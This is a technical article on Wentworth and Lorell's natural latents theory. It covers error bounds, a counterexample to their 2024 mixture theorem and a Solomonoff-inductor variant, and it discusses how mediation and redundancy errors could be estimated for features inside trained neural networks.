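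Wentworth and Lorell called the bound "mediocre" because of the factor of n, and thought a better proof could reduce it a lot. For the channel, though, the bound is exact. Each string is uniformly random in both models, so all 50 bits of divergence come from predicting one string from the other, and the two redraws contribute 50 bits each.

The factor cannot be reduced for larger n either. Suppose Bob expects n independent fair coin flips, and Alice expects the same except that the number of heads is always even. D(P || Q) is 1 bit. Any n − 1 of the flips have the same distribution under both models, but for Alice they determine the remaining flip, which Bob still considers random. Each of the n redraws therefore contributes 1 bit, for a total of n bits. A smaller factor would require further assumptions about the two models.

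### The August 2024 theorem about mixtures

Two months after the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem about latents that remain natural when the weights of a mixture change, in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*. They wanted to know what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. A latent that remains natural for any mixture of markers and cars should describe what they have in common.

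Let P = α1P1 + ... + αkPk be a mixture whose weights add up to 1, and let the same rule P[Λ|X] define the latent throughout. The post considers two kinds of robustness. In the first, the errors are at most ε for every choice of weights. They are then trivially at most ε for each component, because one can put all the weight on that component. This version also covers Alice and Bob, whose models are mixtures of P0 and Q0 with different weights.

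The more ambitious version only requires that, at one set of weights, the errors are at most ε and their gradient with respect to the weights is zero. The claimed conclusion is that each error under component j is at most ε/αj.

For redundancy, this is correct even without the gradient condition. The redundancy error of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the components' errors, so component j's error is at most ε/αj. This bound is weak for a component with a tiny weight. Alice's copy of X1 has an error of 9 × 10^−10 bits under P, and Q0 has a weight of 2^−50, so the theorem allows an error of about a million bits under Q0, which matches the actual error.

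The claim about mediation is false. Let X1 be a fair coin flip. Under P1, X2 always equals X1, and under P2 it is always the opposite. In an equal mixture, X1 and X2 are independent, so a constant latent has no error. If P1 has weight α instead, the mediation error is 1 − h(α), where h(α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. This error is smallest at α = 1/2, so its gradient there is zero. The theorem would then imply that a constant has no mediation error under either component, but it has an error of 1 bit under both.

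The mistake comes from using the letter j for two different things. For a fixed j, the proof averages the logarithm of the whole mixture over Pj. It then applies Jensen's inequality, which replaces the logarithm of a weighted average with the weighted average of the logarithms. The result contains the average of log Pi over Pj for every component i, but the proof treats each of these averages as if it were over Pi. Only the term with i = j is a KL divergence. In the coin example, the other term is minus infinity, so the correct inequality doesn't bound the error.

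Requiring robustness over a small neighbourhood of weights would not repair the theorem. For every α between 0.45 and 0.55, the constant's mediation error is at most 0.007 bits under the mixture but 1 bit under each component. The weights have to vary over a much wider range before robustness over the mixture ensures a small error under each component.

### What remains unprotected

In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (October 2024), Wentworth and Lorell described tiny mixtures as the "main remaining loophole" in their argument. They added that the agents could in principle settle such a disagreement by experiment, since the agents' models make different predictions. Alice and Bob would need only a single use of the channel. In the version where the channel is usually off, they would wait about 5,000 trials on average for it to come on, and longer if it came on more rarely.

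They had also suggested defining naturality over one "true distribution" of the environment instead of over each agent's model. The uniqueness theorems would then apply directly, but the agents cannot fully observe that distribution. If the channel works, Bob's constant has an error of a million bits, and he cannot detect this from his own model.

Mixtures are less of a problem within a single distribution. In July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* placed the remaining hard case of the $500 bounty problem in "tiny-mixtures territory", where methods for normally distributed variables don't work. Lorell's conversion theorem, published the following month, covers these mixtures too, as long as the observables have finitely many values.

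The solution that Wentworth and Lorell prefer for two agents drops averages altogether. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, the agents are Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that give more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. The observables are specific strings of data, and a latent is a string that helps a program to reproduce them. A mediator Λ, together with a separate string for each observable, must give a description of all the data that is within ε bits of the shortest possible. A redund Λ′ must do the same for each observable alone, to within ε′ bits. The theorem then bounds the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ by

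O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for all the data, and O allows for an unspecified constant factor.

Suppose the channel has produced two copies of a random million-bit string. Bob's empty latent requires describing each copy separately, which takes a million more bits than necessary. His latent therefore has a mediation error of about a million bits, however unlikely he thought this outcome was. If the agents use different programming languages, the errors also grow by the length of a translator between the languages. A 50-bit difference in the agents' prior expectations therefore adds only about 50 bits.

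This protection has drawbacks. No algorithm can compute the shortest description of arbitrary data, and the logarithmic term remains even when ε and ε′ are zero. This version of the theorem does not require the two agents to agree on probabilities, but when Wentworth and Lorell recommended it in 2025 as a way around the agreement problem, a reader pointed out that both agents must still observe the same data.

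In the same discussion, another reader pointed out that if approximate agreement were enough for the theorems to hold, even a superintelligent AI would need concepts that translate into human ones wherever its predictions were not much better than ours. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this would follow, but said that the theorems do not always hold under approximate agreement. They expected the same difficulty if the AI and humans started out in agreement and the AI then learned more.

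## Applying the bounds to trained models

A reader of *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, a family of language models made by Meta. One of the post's authors expected that people would usually first find a signal inside the network by whatever method worked, then check whether it satisfied the naturality conditions. If it does, the uniqueness theorems limit how much it can differ from a variable in another agent's model. The reader also asked whether the check would use sampled data or an analysis of the network's mechanism, which the author called "a big open question".

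### Choices that come before any measurement

The observables have to be things that both agents predict, such as two halves of an image or two passages of a document, which any model of the data gives probabilities. Two groups of neurons in one network generally don't qualify, because an agent that never sees the network has no predictions about them. The researcher also has to decide how to divide the data into chunks, which affects every error.

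The candidate latent will usually be an activation, a number that the network computes from its input. An activation contains no random noise, but computers store it to many digits, and half of an image rarely determines the last digits. The deterministic redundancy errors are therefore large. Rounding the activation reduces them but usually increases the mediation error.

All the errors are averages, so they also depend on the distribution used to compute them. Comparing two networks on one dataset avoids having to choose which network's predictions to use, but the result describes the dataset rather than either network's predictions. To compare the agents' own models, a researcher would also need to know how closely the models agree. A limit on the ratio between the models' probabilities would be enough, but a small average divergence would not, because of the problem of tiny mixtures.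 Samples alone cannot establish such a limit, since the outcomes that matter may be too rare to appear.

### Redundancy is easier to measure than mediation

A researcher can estimate an upper bound on H(Λ|X1) by training a separate model to predict Λ from X1. The model's log loss is −log2 of the probability it assigned to the correct value, and its average over new data is at least H(Λ|X1), apart from sampling error. A poor predictor therefore gives a looser bound, but one that is still valid.

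Suppose a two-valued feature in an image classifier can be predicted from the left half of the image with a loss of 0.05 bits and from the right half with a loss of 0.08 bits. By the 2025 theorem, any variable that makes the two halves independent determines the feature to within 0.13 bits, so the best guess of the feature from that variable is wrong at most 6.5% of the time. This guarantee does not depend on the feature's own mediation error or the conversion constant C.

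The mediation error is harder to estimate because it is the difference between H(X2|Λ) and H(X2|X1,Λ). If each half of the image contains 10,000 bits, a 0.1% mistake in either entropy changes the difference by 10 bits. Predictors give upper bounds on both entropies, but subtracting one upper bound from the other does not bound the difference between the entropies.

No method can avoid this problem without assumptions about the data. Let X1 be 1000 random bits, and let X2 be either another 1000 independent random bits or the entry for X1 in a fixed, randomly generated table of 1000-bit strings. The two cases produce indistinguishable data until a value of X1 repeats, which takes around 2^500 samples. Yet a constant latent has a mediation error of zero in the first case and nearly 1000 bits in the second.

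An identity in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* reduces the work. For any latent and any distribution,

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The proof uses only the chain rule. If the latent is a function Γ of the observables, then I(Γ;X) is simply H(Γ), and the stochastic redundancy errors equal the deterministic ones. Rearranging gives

I(X1;X2|Γ) = I(X1;X2) − H(Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2).

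The only term on the right that is hard to estimate is I(X1;X2). It is the same for every Γ, so a researcher can rank candidates by their total deterministic error without estimating it. The best candidate has the highest value of H(Γ) − 2[H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)].

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* uses a similar simplification for any number of observables. When the latent's entropy is fixed, maximizing the sum of I(Λ;Xi) minimizes the mediation and redundancy errors together. Choosing the entropy still involves a trade-off between the two errors, because a latent with less entropy leaves more of the dependence among the observables unexplained.

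### How sampling error enters the bounds

The simplest way to estimate an entropy is to count how often each value occurs and treat the frequencies as probabilities. With this method, independent variables can appear dependent. Suppose X1, X2 and Λ are independent and take ten values each. All three stochastic errors are zero, but with 10,000 samples the estimate of each averages about 0.058 bits, for a total of about 0.18 bits. With C at 96, the resulting bound on the distance between two agents' deterministic latents would be about 34 bits, all of it from sampling error.

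A standard correction subtracts the expected bias and leaves a random error of about 0.003 bits in each estimate. It works here because there are ten samples for every combination of values. Counting fails if no value of X1 or X2 ever repeats, as with images. Each value of X1 then occurs with only one value of the latent, so the estimate of H(Λ|X1) is zero however noisy the latent is. For a latent with two equally common values, the estimated mediation error is about 12.3 bits with 10,000 samples, even if the observables are independent.

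Assuming that the activations are normally distributed reduces the bias but does not remove it. Fitting a normal distribution to two independent groups of 1000 activations gives an apparent mutual information of about 0.72 bits with a million samples, and about 7.2 bits with 100,000.

Mistakes in estimating the errors add up in the uniqueness bounds, because each error appears once. If upper limits on three errors each hold with 99% confidence, their sum is an upper limit on the total error with at least 97% confidence. The conversion theorem multiplies estimation mistakes by C. When C is 96, overestimating a stochastic total by 0.01 bits raises the limit on the deterministic total by 0.96 bits.

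### When both latents are available

A researcher who has both networks can estimate H(Λ′|Λ) directly, without the theorem's bound and its slack. Training a predictor of Λ′ from Λ gives an upper limit on this entropy, whether or not either variable is natural. For two variables with ten values each, even an estimate from simple counts over 10,000 samples is only about 0.007 bits too low.

The bound is useful when the other latent is unknown. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind scientists who want their concepts to survive in future theories, and AI systems whose concepts should remain translatable into human ones. Alice can measure her redundancy errors today, and the guarantee covers every mediator that a later system might use. But she cannot measure the mediation error of a latent she has never seen, so she has to assume that it explains nearly all the dependence between her observables.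 Ordinary training does not ensure that a particular activation does so.

A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's paper describes one such use. A human and an AI start with the same predictions about some future observations. The AI then learns about the observations, and the human, without seeing them, estimates a redundant variable from the AI's latent. The reader cautioned that people often care about things that typical sensors do not even approximately determine. Such things are not redundant variables, so the theorem gives no useful bound for them.

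### What a total error of 0.05 bits guarantees

Suppose two agents share a distribution over X1 and X2 and each adopts a best deterministic latent for it, Γ for Alice and Γ′ for Bob. Neither has calculated the errors of these latents, but someone has shown that a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.05 bits exists. By the conversion theorem, Γ and Γ′ each have a total error of at most C × 0.05 bits. By the uniqueness theorem, the distance between them is at most the sum of their total errors:

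H(Γ|Γ′) + H(Γ′|Γ) ≤ 2 × C × 0.05 bits.

If each latent has K bits of entropy, this distance cannot exceed 2K bits, so the guarantee is informative only if the stochastic total is below K/C. The table gives the guarantee and this threshold in bits.

| C | Guarantee at a total error of 0.05 | Needed for 1-bit latents | Needed for 100-bit latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771, from the first proof | 177 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
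| 96, the lowest proved so far | 9.6 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 2, close to the proved lower bound | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 |

With the current constant and a total error of 0.05 bits, the theorem gives useful information only about latents with more than 4.8 bits each. It also improves on a constant or a copy only if I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all above 4.8 bits.

To see how strict a total error of 0.05 bits is, let X1 and X2 be two records of a fair coin flip that disagree in about 1 of 180 flips. A copy of either record has a total error of 0.05 bits. If Alice copies X1 and Bob copies X2, the distance between their latents is 0.1 bits. The conversion theorem gives an upper bound of 9.6 bits on this distance, although two one-bit variables can never be more than 2 bits apart.

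Alice needs C only if nobody has found a good deterministic latent. If she has one, she can calculate its errors instead. If their total is T, Bob's best latent cannot have a larger total, since both agents use the same distribution. The distance is therefore at most 2T, which is 0.1 bits for the copied records.

Agents who only need to agree on what their latents imply about the observables can also avoid C. If each has a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.05 bits and one of them redraws it given X, the 2023 theorem in its chain-rule form gives

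I(Λ;X|Λ′) + I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ 0.1 bits.

Even a bound of 2T, where T is the total error, allows two best latents to be completely different. When two fair coin flips, X1 and X2, disagree about 11% of the time, a constant and a copy of X1 tie as the best deterministic latents. Each has a total error of 0.5 bits, so the bound is 1 bit. If Alice picks the copy and Bob picks the constant, her latent contains 1 bit and his contains none, so they differ by the full amount the bound allows.

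### Noisy features have a minimum error

The example assumes that a latent with a total error of 0.05 bits exists, which is often impossible for noisy continuous features. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates the smallest errors that any latent can achieve for two normally distributed observables. Let ρ be their correlation, and let τ be the correlation that remains once the latent is known. The mediation error and the smallest possible value of each redundancy error, if the two are equal, are

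m = −½ log2(1 − τ²) and r = ½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 + τ)).

The choice of τ sets the tradeoff between the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. If τ is 0, the latent explains all the correlation, and each redundancy error approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. If τ equals ρ, the latent is a constant. All three errors are equal when τ = ρ/(1 + ρ). Each is then 0.18 bits when ρ is 0.9 and approaches 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1.

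The total m + 2r is smallest at τ = ½ if ρ is above one half. Otherwise, a constant gives the smallest total. The smallest total therefore approaches 0.62 bits for strongly correlated features. A total of 0.05 bits is possible only if the features share no more than 0.05 bits.

At a correlation of 0.99, the features share 2.8 bits of information. Multiplying the smallest total error for a stochastic latent by 96 gives a bound of 59 bits, far more than the 2.8-bit error of a constant latent. If the true factor were 2, the bound would be 1.2 bits and the theorem would be useful. This calculation assumes that the features are finely rounded, since the conversion theorem covers only observables with finitely many values.

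Using more features does not solve the problem. Canonical correlation analysis turns two normally distributed vectors into independent pairs of features, each with its own correlation. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) connects this method with the measures of common information behind natural latents. Both the shared information and the errors add up over the pairs. A hundred pairs, each with a correlation of 0.99, share 280 bits, but the conversion limit grows to 5,900 bits.

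According to *Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026), the best latent over such vectors lowers every correlation above a "waterline" to that level and leaves out the pairs already below it. If the three errors count equally, the waterline is a correlation of one half. The post predicts that as two observers move apart, their shared concepts will lose components one at a time instead of gradually blurring. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* suggests testing this on representations that neural networks have learned.

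### How a poor score can rule out a better latent

A researcher who finds a latent with large errors may want to know whether a better one exists. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* answers this with the latent X′, which is formed by resampling each observable conditional on all the others. If a good natural latent exists, the other observables nearly determine it, so resampling should preserve it while replacing the noise specific to each observable.

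For X′, good redundancy is enough to ensure good mediation. Let X¬j again be all the observables except Xj. The redrawn value X′j has the same joint distribution with X¬j as Xj itself has, so it leaves the same uncertainty about X¬j. Knowing the whole of X′ cannot leave more, which gives

I(Xj;X¬j|X′) ≤ I(X′;X¬j|Xj).

The left side is the dependence that remains between Xj and the other observables given X′, and the right side is a strong redundancy error of X′.

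The competitive bound then compares X′ with any other latent. If some latent has a mediation error of m and strong redundancy errors of at most r, each strong redundancy error of X′ is at most 9m + 7r. The proof has four steps:

1. Any one observable nearly screens off two others from each other, with an error of at most m + r.
2. Removing the two arrows from one observable to the redrawn values of the others therefore costs 2(m + r).
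3. Adding the mediation diagram of the original latent and combining the results for all three observables gives 9m + 6r. The original latent then mediates between X and X′.
4. Each observable nearly gives the original latent, at a cost of r, so it also nearly gives X′.

If the redundancy error of X′ is large, every other latent must have a large value of 9m + 7r. In the earlier example of 24 noisy measurements, X′ had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits, slightly below the strong redundancy error of the measured quantity. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that no latent over the measurements could have 9m + 7r below 2.13 bits.

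The coefficients 9 and 7 are derived for three observables. The same steps with n observables give n² and n² − n + 1, or 576 and 553 for the 24 measurements. With these coefficients, the test rules out an exact mediator only if its redundancy error is below about 0.004 bits, instead of the 0.30 bits that the post's formula implies.

The conclusion for the 24 measurements is still true, and the first step alone proves more than the full argument. Divide all the observables except X1 into two groups, A and B. For any latent,

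I(XA;XB|X1) ≤ m + r.

Given X1, the part of the dependence between the groups that passes through the latent is at most r, and the part that remains once the latent is known is at most m. With 11 of the other measurements in one group and 12 in the other, this dependence totals 1.21 bits. Every latent therefore has m + r of at least 1.21 bits, so 9m + 7r is at least 8.5 bits. This test doesn't require constructing X′ either.

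Both tests need at least three observables. Wentworth and Lorell hadn't found a proof of the competitive bound for two observables, but they expected that one would also improve the constants. In the discussion that included the Llama question, the author described ruling out better latents as a somewhat unusual goal. Ruling them out would help someone designing a toy environment with known natural latents in which to train a system.

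Finding the best latent can be hard even when the whole probability table is available. By the identity above, the exact mediator with the smallest total redundancy error is the one with the least information about the observables. This minimum is called Wyner's common information. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can calculate it for every table unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The smallest total redundancy error of an exact mediator is therefore equally hard to calculate.

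### Testing variables in threes

Wentworth and Lorell's proposal for finding natural latents in data is to look for three measured variables, A, B and C, each of which mediates between the other two. The test calculates

I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A).

The total error is the same whichever of the three variables is treated as the latent, because the same three quantities make up its mediation error and two redundancy errors. If C is 96 and the total error is 0.05 bits, there is a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 4.8 bits.

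Some triples pass for uninteresting reasons. All errors are zero for three independent variables and for three copies of one variable, so a researcher should check how much information each pair shares and whether the variables are duplicates. A triple correctly fails when its variables are jointly dependent but pairwise independent. For example, if A and B are independent fair coin flips and C records whether they match, all three errors are 1 bit.

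A strict threshold would also reject many variables that share a common cause. If three normally distributed variables have pairwise correlations of 0.9, each pair has 1.2 bits of mutual information, and the three errors are 0.18 bits each, the lowest level at which all three can be equal. As the correlation approaches 1, the errors rise towards 0.21 bits. A cutoff of 0.1 bits would therefore exclude every strongly correlated triple of this kind.

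A layer with 4,096 neurons contains about 11 billion triples to search. With so many comparisons, some would pass by chance, so any discovery needs a second test on new data. The method can also miss a latent that no single measured variable represents well.

### Measurements in networks so far

No study published by late 2026 appears to report the mediation and redundancy errors of a variable inside a trained network. *Gaussian Natural Latents* expresses hope that the wider research programme will produce theorems that lead to predictions and then to experiments, but says this "mostly hasn't happened yet".

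The closest measurements cover only redundancy. *Shannon observables* (2025) examines how information about the correct digit is spread over the neurons of a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. During training, redundancy generally increases, meaning that more neurons individually provide information about the digit. "Vulnerability", the dependence of that information on particular neurons, decreases. At the end of training, the two deeper layers of the same size have higher redundancy and lower vulnerability than the first.

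The same work finds higher redundancy and lower vulnerability in convolutional autoencoders with larger bottlenecks. An autoencoder compresses its input into a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs the input from it. The layers that reconstruct the input also have higher redundancy than layers of the same size that compress it.

These trends are in the direction that strong and weak redundancy require, but a single neuron may still leave considerable uncertainty about the digit even as redundancy rises. Neurons may also respond to the slant or thickness of the writing, so they can remain strongly dependent once the digit is known. The digit would then be a poor mediator between them, even if it were highly redundant.

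Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found a related pattern in larger pre-trained networks. Any random subset of a layer's neurons above a certain size is very similar to the whole layer. If that size is less than half the layer, one can choose two non-overlapping groups that both resemble the whole layer, and these groups are promising observables for a natural latent. But representation similarity is not an error in bits, and it does not measure how dependent the groups remain given a candidate latent.

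Methods for lowering the mediation error already exist. A reader of *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* pointed to CorEx ("correlation explanation"), an approach by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan that searches for latents with a small mediation error. A study of natural latents could find latents with such a method and then measure how well each observable predicts them.

### The dispute over loose constants

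Constants matter most for continuous variables. For two large batches of flips of a coin with unknown bias, the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, whatever the size of the batches. If C is 96, the conversion theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. This guarantee improves on a constant latent only when the batches share more than 96 bits of information, which would take about 10^58 flips in each. If C were 2, about 75 flips in each would be enough.

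The bounty's tolerance of 2ε or 3ε reflects the same concern. In *$500 bounty problem*, Wentworth agreed with a reader that a deterministic natural latent always exists if the allowed error is large enough, so that "the whole thing becomes trivial". A theorem with a universal constant avoids this triviality because its error bound goes to zero with the stochastic error. But if a system's stochastic error cannot fall below some minimum, whether the theorem is useful depends on the constant.

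The constant matters much less when the shared cause is discrete. Suppose the coin's bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the latent is the bias together with some unrelated noise. The stochastic errors then fall exponentially with the number of flips. About 45 more flips in each batch reduce them by a factor of 48, enough to offset a constant of 96 instead of 2. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* suggests in a footnote that the error incurred by sharing continuous variables may partly explain why language and the genetic code use discrete symbols.

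*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* also calls its coefficients "fine in a big-O sense" but unattractive. Big-O notation ignores constant factors, and a bound of that kind is enough to show that good latents lead to good latents. Someone who has found a particular feature in a network needs a numerical bound. For a two-valued feature, that bound can be calculated from two predictors using the 2025 theorem, whose constants are all 1. The weakest part of the guarantee is then the assumption that the other agent's latent is a good mediator.
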